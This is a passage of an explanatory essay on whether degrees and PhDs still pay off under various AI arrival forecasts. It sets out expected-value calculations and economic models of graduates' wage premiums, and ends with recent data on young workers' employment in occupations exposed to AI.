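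| AI arrives | Years of extra pay | Share of cost recovered | Kokotajlo's probability | Adds to expected value | Ord's probability | Adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 0 | 0% | 28% | 0 | 9% | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 3 | 28% | 35% | 10 | 21% | 6 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 7 | 62% | 13% | 8 | 16% | 10 |
| January 2037 to 2050 | 16 | 126% | 14% | 18 | 21% | 26 |
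| After 2050 | 32 | 204% | 10% | 20 | 33% | 67 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | | | 100% | 56% of cost | 100% | 110% of cost |

Ord gives only a few points on his curve, so the figures in his column come from a smooth curve drawn through them. Kokotajlo's 24% for later terms is split into 14% before 2050 and 10% after, consistent with the 10% chance of a date more than 25 years away.

On Kokotajlo's figures, the student can expect to recover 56% of the cost of the year of study. To break even, the year would have to raise pay by about 18% instead of 10%. On Ord's figures, the student can expect to recover slightly more than the full cost.

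Most of the expected value of education comes from the possibility that AI surpasses people late. Kokotajlo gave a 24% chance to dates after January 2037, but those dates account for 68% of the value. In Ord's case, they have 54% of the probability and account for 85% of the value. If AI were certain to arrive at Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the student would get three years of premium and recover 28% of the cost, half of the expected recovery across his full range of dates.

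The average four-year degree returns more of its cost than this single year of study, even though the student starts earning later, because its premium is larger relative to its cost. For someone graduating in 2030, it returns about 64% of its cost on Kokotajlo's March figures, 148% on Ord's, and roughly 260% on the Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates. These percentages are averages over all the possible dates. On Kokotajlo's figures, the graduate would have about a 3 in 4 chance of losing money and a small chance of gaining several times the cost.

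The November update gives the early dates more weight. If a student takes the middle of the group's range, a 50% chance before 2028, and uses Ord's dates for the other 50%, the single year of study would recover about 57% of its cost. That is about the same as with Kokotajlo's March figures.

These results depend on the pay premium ending when AI can do the work. If the premium lasted five years longer, the year of study would recover 94% of its cost on Kokotajlo's March figures instead of 56%, and the average degree 114% instead of 64%. If it lasted six years longer, the year of study would break even. But if narrower AI ended the premium five years before the forecast date, the year of study would recover only 34% of its cost on Kokotajlo's figures and 83% on Ord's. A student who accepts a short AI timeline therefore needs to know how long the premium would last afterwards before concluding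 that a degree is a waste.

### Whether a PhD depends on timelines

Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in early 2023 that the decision to do a PhD depends little on timelines. He was considering how much good a person could do, rather than pay, but he used a similar calculation. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years later, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the site's definition. Leaving out that 9%, someone starting a six-year PhD had a 41/91, or 45%, chance of finishing before AGI. If work after AGI were useless, the delay would leave a career with 45% of its value, so a PhD would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective.

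This shortcut makes the delay look worse than it is, because losing a career that AGI would have cut short after three years matters less than losing a long one. If AGI arrived after 3 years in the early cases, 14 years if it came between 2029 and 2050, and 35 years if it came later, the person would have an average of 10.5 working years without the PhD and 6.1 with it. The delayed career would keep nearly 60% of its value, so a PhD that made someone 1.7 times as effective would make up for the delay.

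Lawsen thought personal fit could easily matter more than this. PhDs differ in how much direction and support the supervisor gives, how closely the research group works together and how many classes the student must take. A good researcher in the right group might gain far more than a factor of two, while other people should not do a PhD whatever the AI timeline. Lawsen also objected to treating a PhD as six years of delay, because it is more like a junior research job and some students produce important work before they finish. Some careers require a PhD, so a person who skips it moves to a different career instead of starting the same one six years earlier.

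Lawsen conceded that someone who can enter a field without a PhD should try that first, and that very short timelines weaken the case for a PhD taken purely to build skills. Lawsen also accepted that such timelines make it more likely that today's methods will lead to AGI, and that researchers can study the most advanced models more easily in industry than at a university.

A commenter agreed about medians and personal fit but thought the conclusion went too far. The commenter argued that because people now expected AGI sooner, fewer people should do PhDs than before, and those who did should be better suited to them. Lawsen replied that different timelines don't change the value of the options much, while personal fit changes it a great deal. The commenter disputed the claim about timelines.

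Current forecasts support the commenter's side of that dispute. Lawsen's own shortcut, applied to six years from January 2027, gives a 37% chance of finishing before AGI on Kokotajlo's March figures, so the PhD would have to make someone 2.7 times as effective. On Ord's figures, the chance is about 70% and the required multiple is 1.4. On the expert panel's, the chance is over 80% and the multiple is less than 1.25. Many PhDs might be worth doing on the panel's forecast but not on Kokotajlo's. Fit can still matter more than timelines for a particular person, because a student who would dislike research should not do a PhD even if AGI is a century away.

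### Planning for the whole range of dates

Ord argues that people should not choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Individual experts are also very unsure. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave a 1 in 4 chance to dates more than a decade away.

Ord warns that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to choose the date they like best. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Likewise, a student shouldn't adopt the panel's 2050 because they want to stay at university, or 2027 because they want to leave. Waiting for the experts to agree is unlikely to help, because Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until the events happen.

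Ord favours some preparation for transformative AI arriving early, and thinks governments and universities should do more of it. But he thinks people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to produce results, including PhDs. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

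Education usually loses more of its value than Ord's book does, because the book in his example has its effect after five years, while a graduate collects the return on a degree gradually over a career. Under Ord's probabilities, the value of the year of study falls from 231% of its cost to 110%. The year is still worth taking, but only because its return was so high to begin with.

Ord's advice is also partly for groups. A community of people working on AI can prepare for AGI coming early or late by having some members do PhDs and others go straight into jobs, but one student can't do both at once.

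People who study to influence AI also have a reason to care about early dates that does not apply to pay. Multiplier, a newsletter, considers a two-year master's degree in public policy that would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. If the cut-off is the end of 2033, the person could work seven years without the degree or five with it, and five years at 1.4 times the effect also comes to seven. The degree comes out slightly ahead if the calculation uses a range of dates instead of a single one.

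The newsletter then estimates when the important decisions about AI will be made and when one more person could affect them most. It puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032 and 20% from 2033 to 2036. Without the degree, the person would be at work for all 60 points. With it, they would miss the first 15 and multiply the other 45 by 1.4, which gives 63. But the author thinks work before 2029 might count three times as much, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and governments matter. The degree then loses, about 60 to 87. The author says the weights may be quite wrong. A student who mainly wants higher pay has no reason to triple the weight of 2027 and 2028, so the same AI timeline can favour a master's for that student and count against it for someone hoping to shape AI policy.

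## What happens to educated workers' pay once AI can do their work

A degree repays much more of its cost if graduates keep their wage premium for a few years after AI can do their work. Whether to expect this depends on what sets a worker's pay when a machine can do the same job. Premise 2 of the short-timeline argument is that an educated skill earns nothing extra once AI can do the work. Economists' models differ on when the premium disappears, and in some of them a few skills keep it permanently.

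### Comparative advantage

Even if AI were better than people at every task, people might still do some of the work. While computing power is scarce, using it for one task leaves less for others, so it can make sense to leave some tasks to people. Economists explain this with *comparative advantage*. A person or machine has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output to do it than another person or machine would.

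The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished in 2026. The table shows the value that one unit of computing power and one hour of a doctor's time could each produce. The 50 dollars for the doctor's engineering is an assumption, because Smith gives no figure for it.

| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
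| One hour of a doctor's time | $200 | $50 |

The AI and the doctor together produce $1,050 if the AI does the medicine and the doctor does the engineering, but $2,200 if they swap. An engineering firm would pay up to $2,000 for the unit of computing power, and a hospital that paid that much would lose $1,000 on every appointment. The hospital therefore hires the doctor, who can earn up to $200 an hour even though AI is five times better at medicine.

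This arrangement lasts only while computing power is expensive. One unit does as much medicine as five hours of the doctor's time, so no hospital will pay the doctor more per hour than a fifth of the unit's price. At $2,000 a unit, that ceiling is $400, which is more than the doctor's hour is worth and makes no difference. At $1,000 the ceiling is $200. If the price falls to $500, the doctor can charge at most $100, and at $150 only $30. In symbols,

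$$w \le p \times \alpha$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $p$ the price of a unit of computing power, and $\alpha$ the number of units that would replace an hour of the person's work, here 0.2. Better software lowers $\alpha$, so it can reduce pay even if the price of computing stays the same.

Suppose the doctor could earn $30 an hour without medical training, in work that AI can't do. Medical training adds $170 an hour to the doctor's pay until the price of computing power drops below $1,000, and adds nothing once the price reaches $150. If the price halved every two years, this premium would take about five and a half years to disappear, even though AI would be the better doctor throughout.

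Smith doubts that cheap computing would make comparative advantage irrelevant. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and richer people find more valuable uses for AI, which pushes its price back up. They also pay more for one another's services. If average income reached $10 million, he thinks, people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Smith's argument requires some limit on AI that doesn't also apply to people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, but a shortage of energy or land isn't, because people need both. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their owners had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

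Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage sets no lower limit on pay. It shows that people gain by trading with AI, but the gain could be too small to buy food. Barnett starts from a standard equation for output:

$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

Here $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $A$ is the level of technology. AGI acts like a huge increase in $L$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, quadrupling labour with the same capital halves the wage. Quadrupling capital as well would restore it. But if production also needs land, which is in fixed supply, $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1, and the wage falls even when labour and capital grow together.

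Better technology could outweigh this for many years, though Barnett expects progress to slow as it nears physical limits. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. People might still live well on dividends or government payments.

Comparative advantage is a reason to expect that people will have some paid work, but it doesn't imply that they will work in the field they trained for or earn more because of their training. Smith himself worries that medical work could shift from people to AI and back within a decade, after medical schools had declined.

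### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years before AI can do everything. They divide work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They then rank the tasks by how much computing a machine needs to perform them, which differs from how difficult people find them. Walking over uneven ground is easy for most people but takes a machine far more computing than arithmetic does.

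As technology advances, machines become able to do ever more complex tasks. At first this raises wages. Output grows, and people's work in the remaining tasks becomes more valuable because the economy needs all the tasks together. But the people whom machines replace move into those remaining tasks, and the extra competition pushes pay down. This second effect grows stronger as fewer tasks remain. Eventually the tasks that need people are too few to occupy everyone, and some people work alongside machines at tasks that machines can do. From then on, a worker earns no more than the machine that could replace them. The economy reaches this point when the share of tasks that machines can do is

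$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K+L}$$

with capital $K$ and labour $L$ both measured by the amount of work they can do. If the two are equal, wages reach the machine level when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, that happens at 91%. In one example with this ratio, wages grow quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. A student who judged the future by recent pay would get almost no warning.

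Building more machines and other capital raises wages again, because it makes the remaining human labour scarce. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios of how this could play out.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages | Someone who starts a four-year degree at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, roughly in line with output | Has a full career |
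| AGI in 20 years | All | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Works for some years before the collapse |
| AGI in 5 years | All | Collapse after about 3 years | Graduates after the collapse |
| Burst of automation | Many at once, then a few each year | Collapse early, recover from about year 9 | Graduates into the slump, about 5 years before the recovery |

The results depend mainly on whether the complexity of human work has a limit. Korinek and Suh assume it does in the AGI scenarios, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computing. Without a limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can rise forever if there are enough of them. If scarce land or minerals are a bottleneck, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and fall to the machine level after 25.

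The workers in these four simulations are all identical, so the collapse affects everyone's pay and isn't evidence about the education premium. Korinek and Suh also sketch a version in which workers differ in the most complex task they can perform. Once machines can do that task, the worker's pay drops to the machine level, and people with the most human capital lose the most. Those who can still do harder tasks keep earning more, and a shrinking minority may earn ever higher wages.

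In that version, a degree pays only if it teaches tasks that machines still can't do when the student graduates. Complexity here also means how hard a task is for a machine, so a long education doesn't necessarily put a graduate ahead of a plumber.

Korinek and Suh give one reason people may still be paid for a job after AI can do it. If AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, there won't yet be enough computing capacity to run it on all of them, so people keep working at first. Their pay falls as capacity grows. It recovers once everyone has moved to other work, but by then graduates are no longer using their original skills.

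### What it costs to replace a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes *bottleneck* work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy, moving goods and doing science. Supplementary work might include hospitality, the arts, design and the work of judges.

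In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does every type of bottleneck work. People may do some of it too, but comparative advantage doesn't reserve any type for them alone. Suppose AI did all the science and people grew all the food. Computing power would grow every year and science with it, but the food supply would stay the same and hold back the rest of the economy. Some computing power would therefore go to growing food as well.

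A person who does bottleneck work then earns exactly the value of the computing power they save, so the ceiling in the doctor example, $p \times \alpha$, becomes the wage. Restrepo expects the price of computing power to settle above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses, so wages stay above zero too. Supplementary workers earn less than their ceiling. Employers would replace them with AI if their pay rose above it.

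In this model, education can still raise pay if it teaches things that AI needs a lot of computing power to reproduce. If replacing an hour of a plumber's work took three times as much computing power as replacing an hour of an accountant's, the plumber would earn three times as much, however long each had trained. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also separates pay from the level of skill, but makes it depend on whether people can measure the results of the work. If they can, the cost of automating the work falls sharply, and pay falls with it. The paper calls the premium on unmeasurable work "precarious" because better measurement could end it.

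Restrepo also argues that AGI can't make workers worse off as a group, because they could always form a zone without AI and earn what they earned before. Their total pay therefore doesn't fall, although it shrinks towards zero as a share of the economy.

Graduates can lose even if the total rises. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy without any computing power or automation, not from today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain relative to today, because wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The zone would also have to compete with AI for land and energy.

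In the model, how quickly a premium would end depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over each job gradually and pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and software holds AI back, employers adopt AI as soon as it can do the job, and pay can drop suddenly. A graduate could hope for several more years of premium in the first case, but in the second the premium would end once AI could do the work.

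Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, and think that AI could remain too expensive for many tasks long after it can do them. They cite Svanberg and colleagues' analysis of computer vision, which estimated that employing people would make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Office workers may get a shorter delay. Bara (2025) writes in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that language models need far less computing to reason than robots need to handle objects or navigate.

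### The last task

In most jobs, AI may become able to do some tasks years before others, and pay can rise in the meantime. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the rest, so one badly done task spoils the whole. The title refers to the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

Suppose a lawyer divides the day equally between research and advising clients, and the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it. Output is the product of the two qualities, 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI then takes over the research at a quality of 0.8, the lawyer can spend the whole day advising, which raises the quality of the advice to 1 and output to 0.8. Output has more than tripled, and it would be zero without the lawyer, so the lawyer can ask for a large raise.

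If AI can later advise clients with a quality of 0.8 too, the firm can produce 0.64 with no lawyer at all. Keeping the lawyer adds only 0.16, which is less than the lawyer produced before AI. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, workers who do the only bottleneck tasks that AI can't do earn a premium for being scarce, and lose it when AI can do the last of those tasks.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of exposure, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many people it will displace. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that introducing AI is costly, so firms have more reason to do it when AI can replace the whole job. This puts jobs with few tasks at the greatest risk. The pay premium from a course that leads to a varied job should therefore last longer, and it may grow before it disappears. This depends on AI mastering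 the job's tasks at different times, because if it mastered them all at once, pay would fall without rising first.

Pay in a job can also stay high while the chance of getting one falls. In Edhan and Hellman's model (*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, 2026), total pay shrinks near full automation because fewer jobs still need a person, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Suppose graduate jobs still paid $80,000, but only half of graduates found one and the rest earned $47,000, the same as workers without a degree. The expected premium would halve, even though salaries in graduate jobs hadn't changed.

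### Pay levels and the education premium

A degree pays for itself through the gap between what graduates and other workers earn, so high wages don't guarantee that it will. For example, if graduates earn $80,000 a year and other workers earn $47,000, AI could eliminate the premium by raising other workers' pay to $80,000, without making anyone poorer. Halving both groups' pay would make everyone poorer, but graduates would still earn $16,500 a year more than other workers.

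Higher pay for manual work also makes study more expensive, because students give up more pay. The median American degree costs about $30,000 in fees and $150,000 in lost pay. If pay without a degree rose by 20% and graduates' pay stayed the same, the lost pay would rise to $180,000 and the yearly pay gap would shrink from $33,000 to $23,600. At that gap, graduates would need about 9 years to recover the total cost, instead of 5.5.

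Bara shows how the gap could close while wages are still rising. He adapts Restrepo's model to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find hard, such as mathematics, are easy to automate, while things people do without effort, such as moving and handling objects, are hard to automate. In his example, replacing an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. Computing power grows by about 22% a year, so there is enough to do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92.

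For the eighty years in between, workers as a group earn half of all income by doing physical work. Their wages rise by about 10% a year because output keeps growing with computing power, but training for office work earns them nothing extra.

The dates mean little because Bara's figures are rough and his economy has only about 500,000 workers. If computing power doubled every year, the same calculation would give about 3 years for mental work and 27 for physical work. Korinek and Suh think advances in robotics may affect manual jobs much as AI affects office jobs. In that case, the pay gap might close because everyone's pay had fallen.

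The pay gap could also reverse. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) describes a point at which AI has lowered cognitive workers' pay so far that they would do better in manual jobs. An education that leads to office work would stop paying off at roughly that point, which the paper treats as separate from the point at which AI reaches human-level performance.

Training fewer graduates might not restore their wage premium. In the race between education and technology that Goldin and Katz described, a shortage of graduates raises their pay. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace perfectly earn the price of the AI that does the same work, so their pay falls as that AI gets cheaper. Workers who complement AI earn more throughout. The ratio between the two groups' pay doesn't depend on how many people are in each, so a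 profession that AI could replace wouldn't raise its pay by training fewer members.

AI could nevertheless widen the pay gap before closing it. *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium* (2023) compares AI with industrial robots, which mainly replace less educated workers. In that comparison, the skill premium is highest with many robots and no AI. More AI lowers highly skilled workers' pay if it can replace them more easily than less skilled workers can, but raises their pay if it is a poor replacement for them. The premium might therefore grow while AI still requires expert help and shrink once it doesn't. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) also allows for AI creating a "super-skill premium" for the very best workers while holding down pay for everyone else with the same kind of skill. The average premium would then be a poor guide to what an average student could expect.

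### Work that still needs a person

The price of computing wouldn't limit a worker's pay if customers or the law insisted on a person. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists eight reasons why people might still have work after AGI, even if robots could do physical work too. He expects four of them to fade:

- Employers need time to obtain and install AI systems and robots. Consultants and car workers may lose their jobs before government employees do, because their employers face more competition.
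- Some knowledge exists only in practice. Robots might take a while to learn to restore antique clocks.
- Many people will trust a human professional more than a machine. Korinek expects doctors, lawyers and financial advisers to become a "human veneer" who pass on what AI recommends.
- The law requires judges, lawmakers and company officers to be people, and reserves many medical and legal services for licensed professionals.

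The other four reasons come from what people value, and Korinek thinks they could last longer. Parents may want a human carer for their children, and patients may want a therapist who has felt pain. Sports fans and ballet audiences want to watch other people test their limits. Many religions require a person to perform their rites. And someone has to judge whether AI systems are acting in line with human values, and Korinek thinks only people can ultimately do that.

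He thinks the most useful education before AGI would teach people to work with AI and to recognise when it needs human judgement. After AGI, education would raise earnings mainly by preparing people for the jobs on his list. He expects demand for higher education to fall sharply, and degrees to lose much of their value as signals to employers. Basic schooling would be less affected because it does more than teach job skills.

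Several of the jobs that Korinek expects to last longest don't need a degree. Childcare, sport and performance could employ people and even pay them well, without paying more to those with more schooling. Therapists, clergy and people who oversee AI usually need more education, and might still earn more for it if customers or employers insisted on the training. Legal rules protect that extra pay more directly. A law that only a qualified doctor may prescribe a drug creates demand for the qualification itself, even if the doctor adds nothing to the AI's advice.

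Economists disagree about how strongly people would prefer human workers. Restrepo doubts that patients would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was always available. Thompson and colleagues reply that no amount of computing could replace an athlete, because the human struggle makes sport valuable. They add that people spend more of their money on health care, entertainment and education as they grow richer.

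Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs". In their model, enough of them would keep human labour scarce and wages rising throughout the economy, even when machines could do everything. A government could also keep wages rising by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, this would work if it began around year 14, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that there may not be enough nostalgic jobs for everyone who wants one. People still keep horses for pleasure, for example, but far fewer than they once kept for transport.

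For a medical student, the law may matter more than any of these preferences. Korinek expects some countries to allow AI doctors eventually to improve access to health care, and patients who grow up with AI may not object. The future pay of a student who enrols now therefore depends partly on how long lawmakers keep requiring human doctors after AI becomes better at the job.

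## Whether education pays more or less while AI is spreading

The payback calculations so far assume that AI does not change the education premium until the cut-off date, but AI could raise or lower it long before then. If AI raised the premium on the average American degree by half, the degree would pay for itself about 5 years after graduation instead of 7, without discounting. If AI halved the premium, the degree would take almost twice as long to pay for itself.

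Economists have long argued that schooling pays best when technology is changing quickly, which would make the years before AI surpasses people unusually good for graduates. But AI can do reasoning and writing, which earlier technologies mostly left to people.

### Schooling and change

Theodore Schultz, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the theory of human capital, made his version of the argument in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974). A *disequilibrium* is a period when people haven't yet adjusted to a change in prices or technology. Anyone who notices the change early and works out how to respond can profit until others catch up. Schultz thought that schooling builds this ability and is therefore worth most when changes keep coming.

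His ideas came largely from farming. Where families have used the same seeds and tools for generations, they have learned from experience how to get the most from their land, and schooling adds little. New seeds and fertilisers make that experience less useful. Farmers have to find out what is available, judge whether it suits their fields and decide how much to buy. In agriculture, returns to schooling seem to increase substantially when a country starts to modernise its farms.

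Nelson and Phelps (1966) had already modeled a similar idea in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They started from the observation that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt productive innovations earlier. These farmers could follow the farm journals and the Department of Agriculture's advice, so they were less likely to pick a bad idea. Farmers who learned less from the journals were wise to wait until better-educated friends had tried a new method. Nelson and Phelps acknowledged that family background might explain some of this pattern, because prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

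In their first model, education shortens the delay between the invention of a technique and its use:

$$A(t) = F_0\,e^{g(t-\ell)}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology in use, $F_0$ the best technology known at the start, $g$ the yearly rate at which the best technology improves, and $\ell$ the delay in years. Suppose education cuts the delay from five years to four. If technology improves by 2% a year, the educated manager's methods are about 2% better than the other manager's. At 10% a year, they are about 10.5% better. If technology doesn't improve, education makes no difference.

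In the second model, which is more realistic, managers catch up faster the further behind they are, and education speeds this up. Suppose an educated manager closes the gap at a rate of 25% a year and a less educated one at 20%. The educated manager's methods will eventually be 1.9% better than the other's if technology improves by 2% a year, and 7.1% better if it improves by 10% a year. Faster change still raises the value of education, though by less than in the first model.

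Nelson and Phelps also pointed out that other people copy successful innovators. Some of the benefit of a farmer's education therefore goes to the neighbours, which makes the social return higher than the private one.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), Eric Hanushek, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the same reasoning to predict that AI will make a good education more valuable. He calls the view that AI will reduce the value of education "quite wrong". Hanushek notes that the United States rewards skill more than almost any other developed country. He attributes this partly to how often American jobs and industries change, because skilled people adapt more easily. He expects AI to bring more change, so that skilled people earn more and less skilled people earn less.

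Hanushek also estimates that the average American student today will earn 8% less over a lifetime than one educated a decade earlier, because test scores have fallen. This figure depends on what skills were worth in the past. The loss will be larger if AI makes skills more valuable and smaller if AI replaces them. Hanushek's evidence that AI will make skills more valuable is what skilled people earned before AI could do much of their work.

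In a February 2026 Taipei Times article, Pinelopi Goldberg, a Yale professor and former chief economist of the World Bank, gives a different reason for staying in education. Learning on the job works best when people know which jobs will be in demand. Nobody knows that now, so Goldberg thinks it is a mistake to skip college to start work early. She recommends a general education in reasoning, careful reading, clear writing and weighing evidence, which she expects to stay useful longer than narrow technical skills.

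Goldberg's argument depends on how uncertain the future is, while Hanushek's depends on how fast the economy changes. Even if the economy changed slowly, her advice would make sense as long as nobody could predict the direction of change. But it also depends on some general skills keeping their value, whichever jobs survive.

In the World Bank's *How Can We Equip People to Ride the AI Wave*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, applies Schultz's argument to AI and looks for evidence on what makes people adaptable. He analyses tests of "adaptive problem solving" from 30 countries, which measure how well people reach a goal when the situation is changing and no method is immediately available. The scores correlated at 0.81 with literacy and 0.84 with numeracy. Hardly anyone did badly in reading and mathematics but well in adaptive problem solving.

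Demombynes suspects that literacy and numeracy partly cause adaptability, but acknowledges that all three scores might just reflect how good people are at tests. Once he knew someone's literacy and numeracy, their level of education added almost nothing to his prediction of their adaptability. If adaptability is what will pay, these results support teaching every child to read and count more strongly than they support a fourth year of college. In low- and middle-income countries, 70% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text.

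### Why AI may be different

The historical case for education during technological change relies heavily on what Goldin and Katz called the race between education and technology. New technology increases the demand for educated workers, and schools increase the supply. The wage premium for education rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster.

Chandar's *Learning is Augmentation* reports that fewer than 10% of young Americans finished secondary school in 1910, but by 1940, 73% of those aged 14 to 17 were enrolled. Productivity grew rapidly over the following decades and inequality fell. In the last half century, years of schooling have grown more slowly, and graduates' relative pay rose until the early 2000s. Education can therefore make a country richer while graduates' pay premium is falling.

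In this history, people with more schooling moved into the jobs that machines couldn't do. AI can do many of those jobs too. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes GDPval, a test of common professional tasks that took people seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the answers of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, at least as good as the professionals' in 83% of cases.

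Tawil also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks people will find it harder to move to other work this time because AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields at once. Amodei contrasts this with earlier technologies, which improved over decades, affected particular industries and left people clear roles, such as operating the machines.

This objection is compatible with Schultz's view that schooling is valuable because it helps people respond to change, and not only because it teaches them tasks. A graduate whose first skill became obsolete could still learn the next one faster than others. Schultz's argument would fail only if AI also reduced educated people's advantage in adapting.

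AI might reduce the advantage that educated people have in adopting new technology. A farmer who can't follow a technical journal can now ask an AI whether a new seed suits the soil. In the experiment Chalkbeat describes, AI shrank the lead of highly educated people on a workplace-style problem. Suppose that, in Nelson and Phelps's first model, AI advice cut the delay in adopting new methods to six months for the less educated manager and five months for the educated one. Even with technology improving by 10% a year, the educated manager's methods would be only 0.8% better, down from 10.5%.

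Goldberg answers that people have to know what to ask an AI and how to interpret its reply. She thinks the most gifted and motivated could manage without formal education, but that most people need it. Her argument is plausible while AI makes mistakes that an educated user can catch, but becomes less convincing as AI gets better at working out what a user needs. Goldberg accepts that AI already summarises texts, writes programs and solves quantitative problems well, and wants schools to concentrate on the underlying concepts.

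Chandar, who learned in a week with Claude what would usually have taken months, adds that AI could make learning faster. If a course took half as long, a student would give up half as much pay and need about half as many years to recover it. But AI would also help people without degrees catch up, so the premium could fall along with the cost of education.

### The flat premium and graduate unemployment

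The American college premium is the most direct measure of whether degrees still pay. It was already roughly flat when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can't explain why the premium stopped growing.

The slowdown may partly reflect a change in who goes to college. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work by Chandar, which found that a decline in graduates' average skills accounts for a sizeable share of the slowdown. If so, a student of a given ability may still gain more from a degree than the flat average suggests.

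However, average pay across all working graduates would respond slowly to a change that affects only new ones, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small share of the workforce. The average also excludes graduates without jobs. The pay premium could therefore stay high for years after the prospects of new graduates had worsened.

Unemployment among recent graduates would react sooner, but it measures whether they can find work, not how much their degrees add to their pay. It can also rise even if AI has no effect. American employers have lately been hiring and dismissing fewer people, which protects those who already have jobs and hurts those looking for a first one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people in AI-exposed occupations more often enter the labour market at 22 or later, because the jobs tend to require a degree, so a general slowdown in hiring can look like a problem with AI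 or with degrees. Chalkbeat concludes that most of the data don't support claims that AI has already ruined graduates' job prospects.

A slow start still makes a degree less profitable. If a graduate takes an extra six months to find a first job that pays $60,000 a year, they lose $30,000 in pay, which extends the payback period from about 7 years to just over 8. Halving the premium would be a much larger loss.

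### Young Americans in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to study how young workers have fared since ChatGPT appeared. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work large language models could do.

Their main measure is employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

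The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether other differences between more and less exposed jobs could explain the gap. The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records going back to 2018.

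| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap at ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Gap at ages 41–49 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

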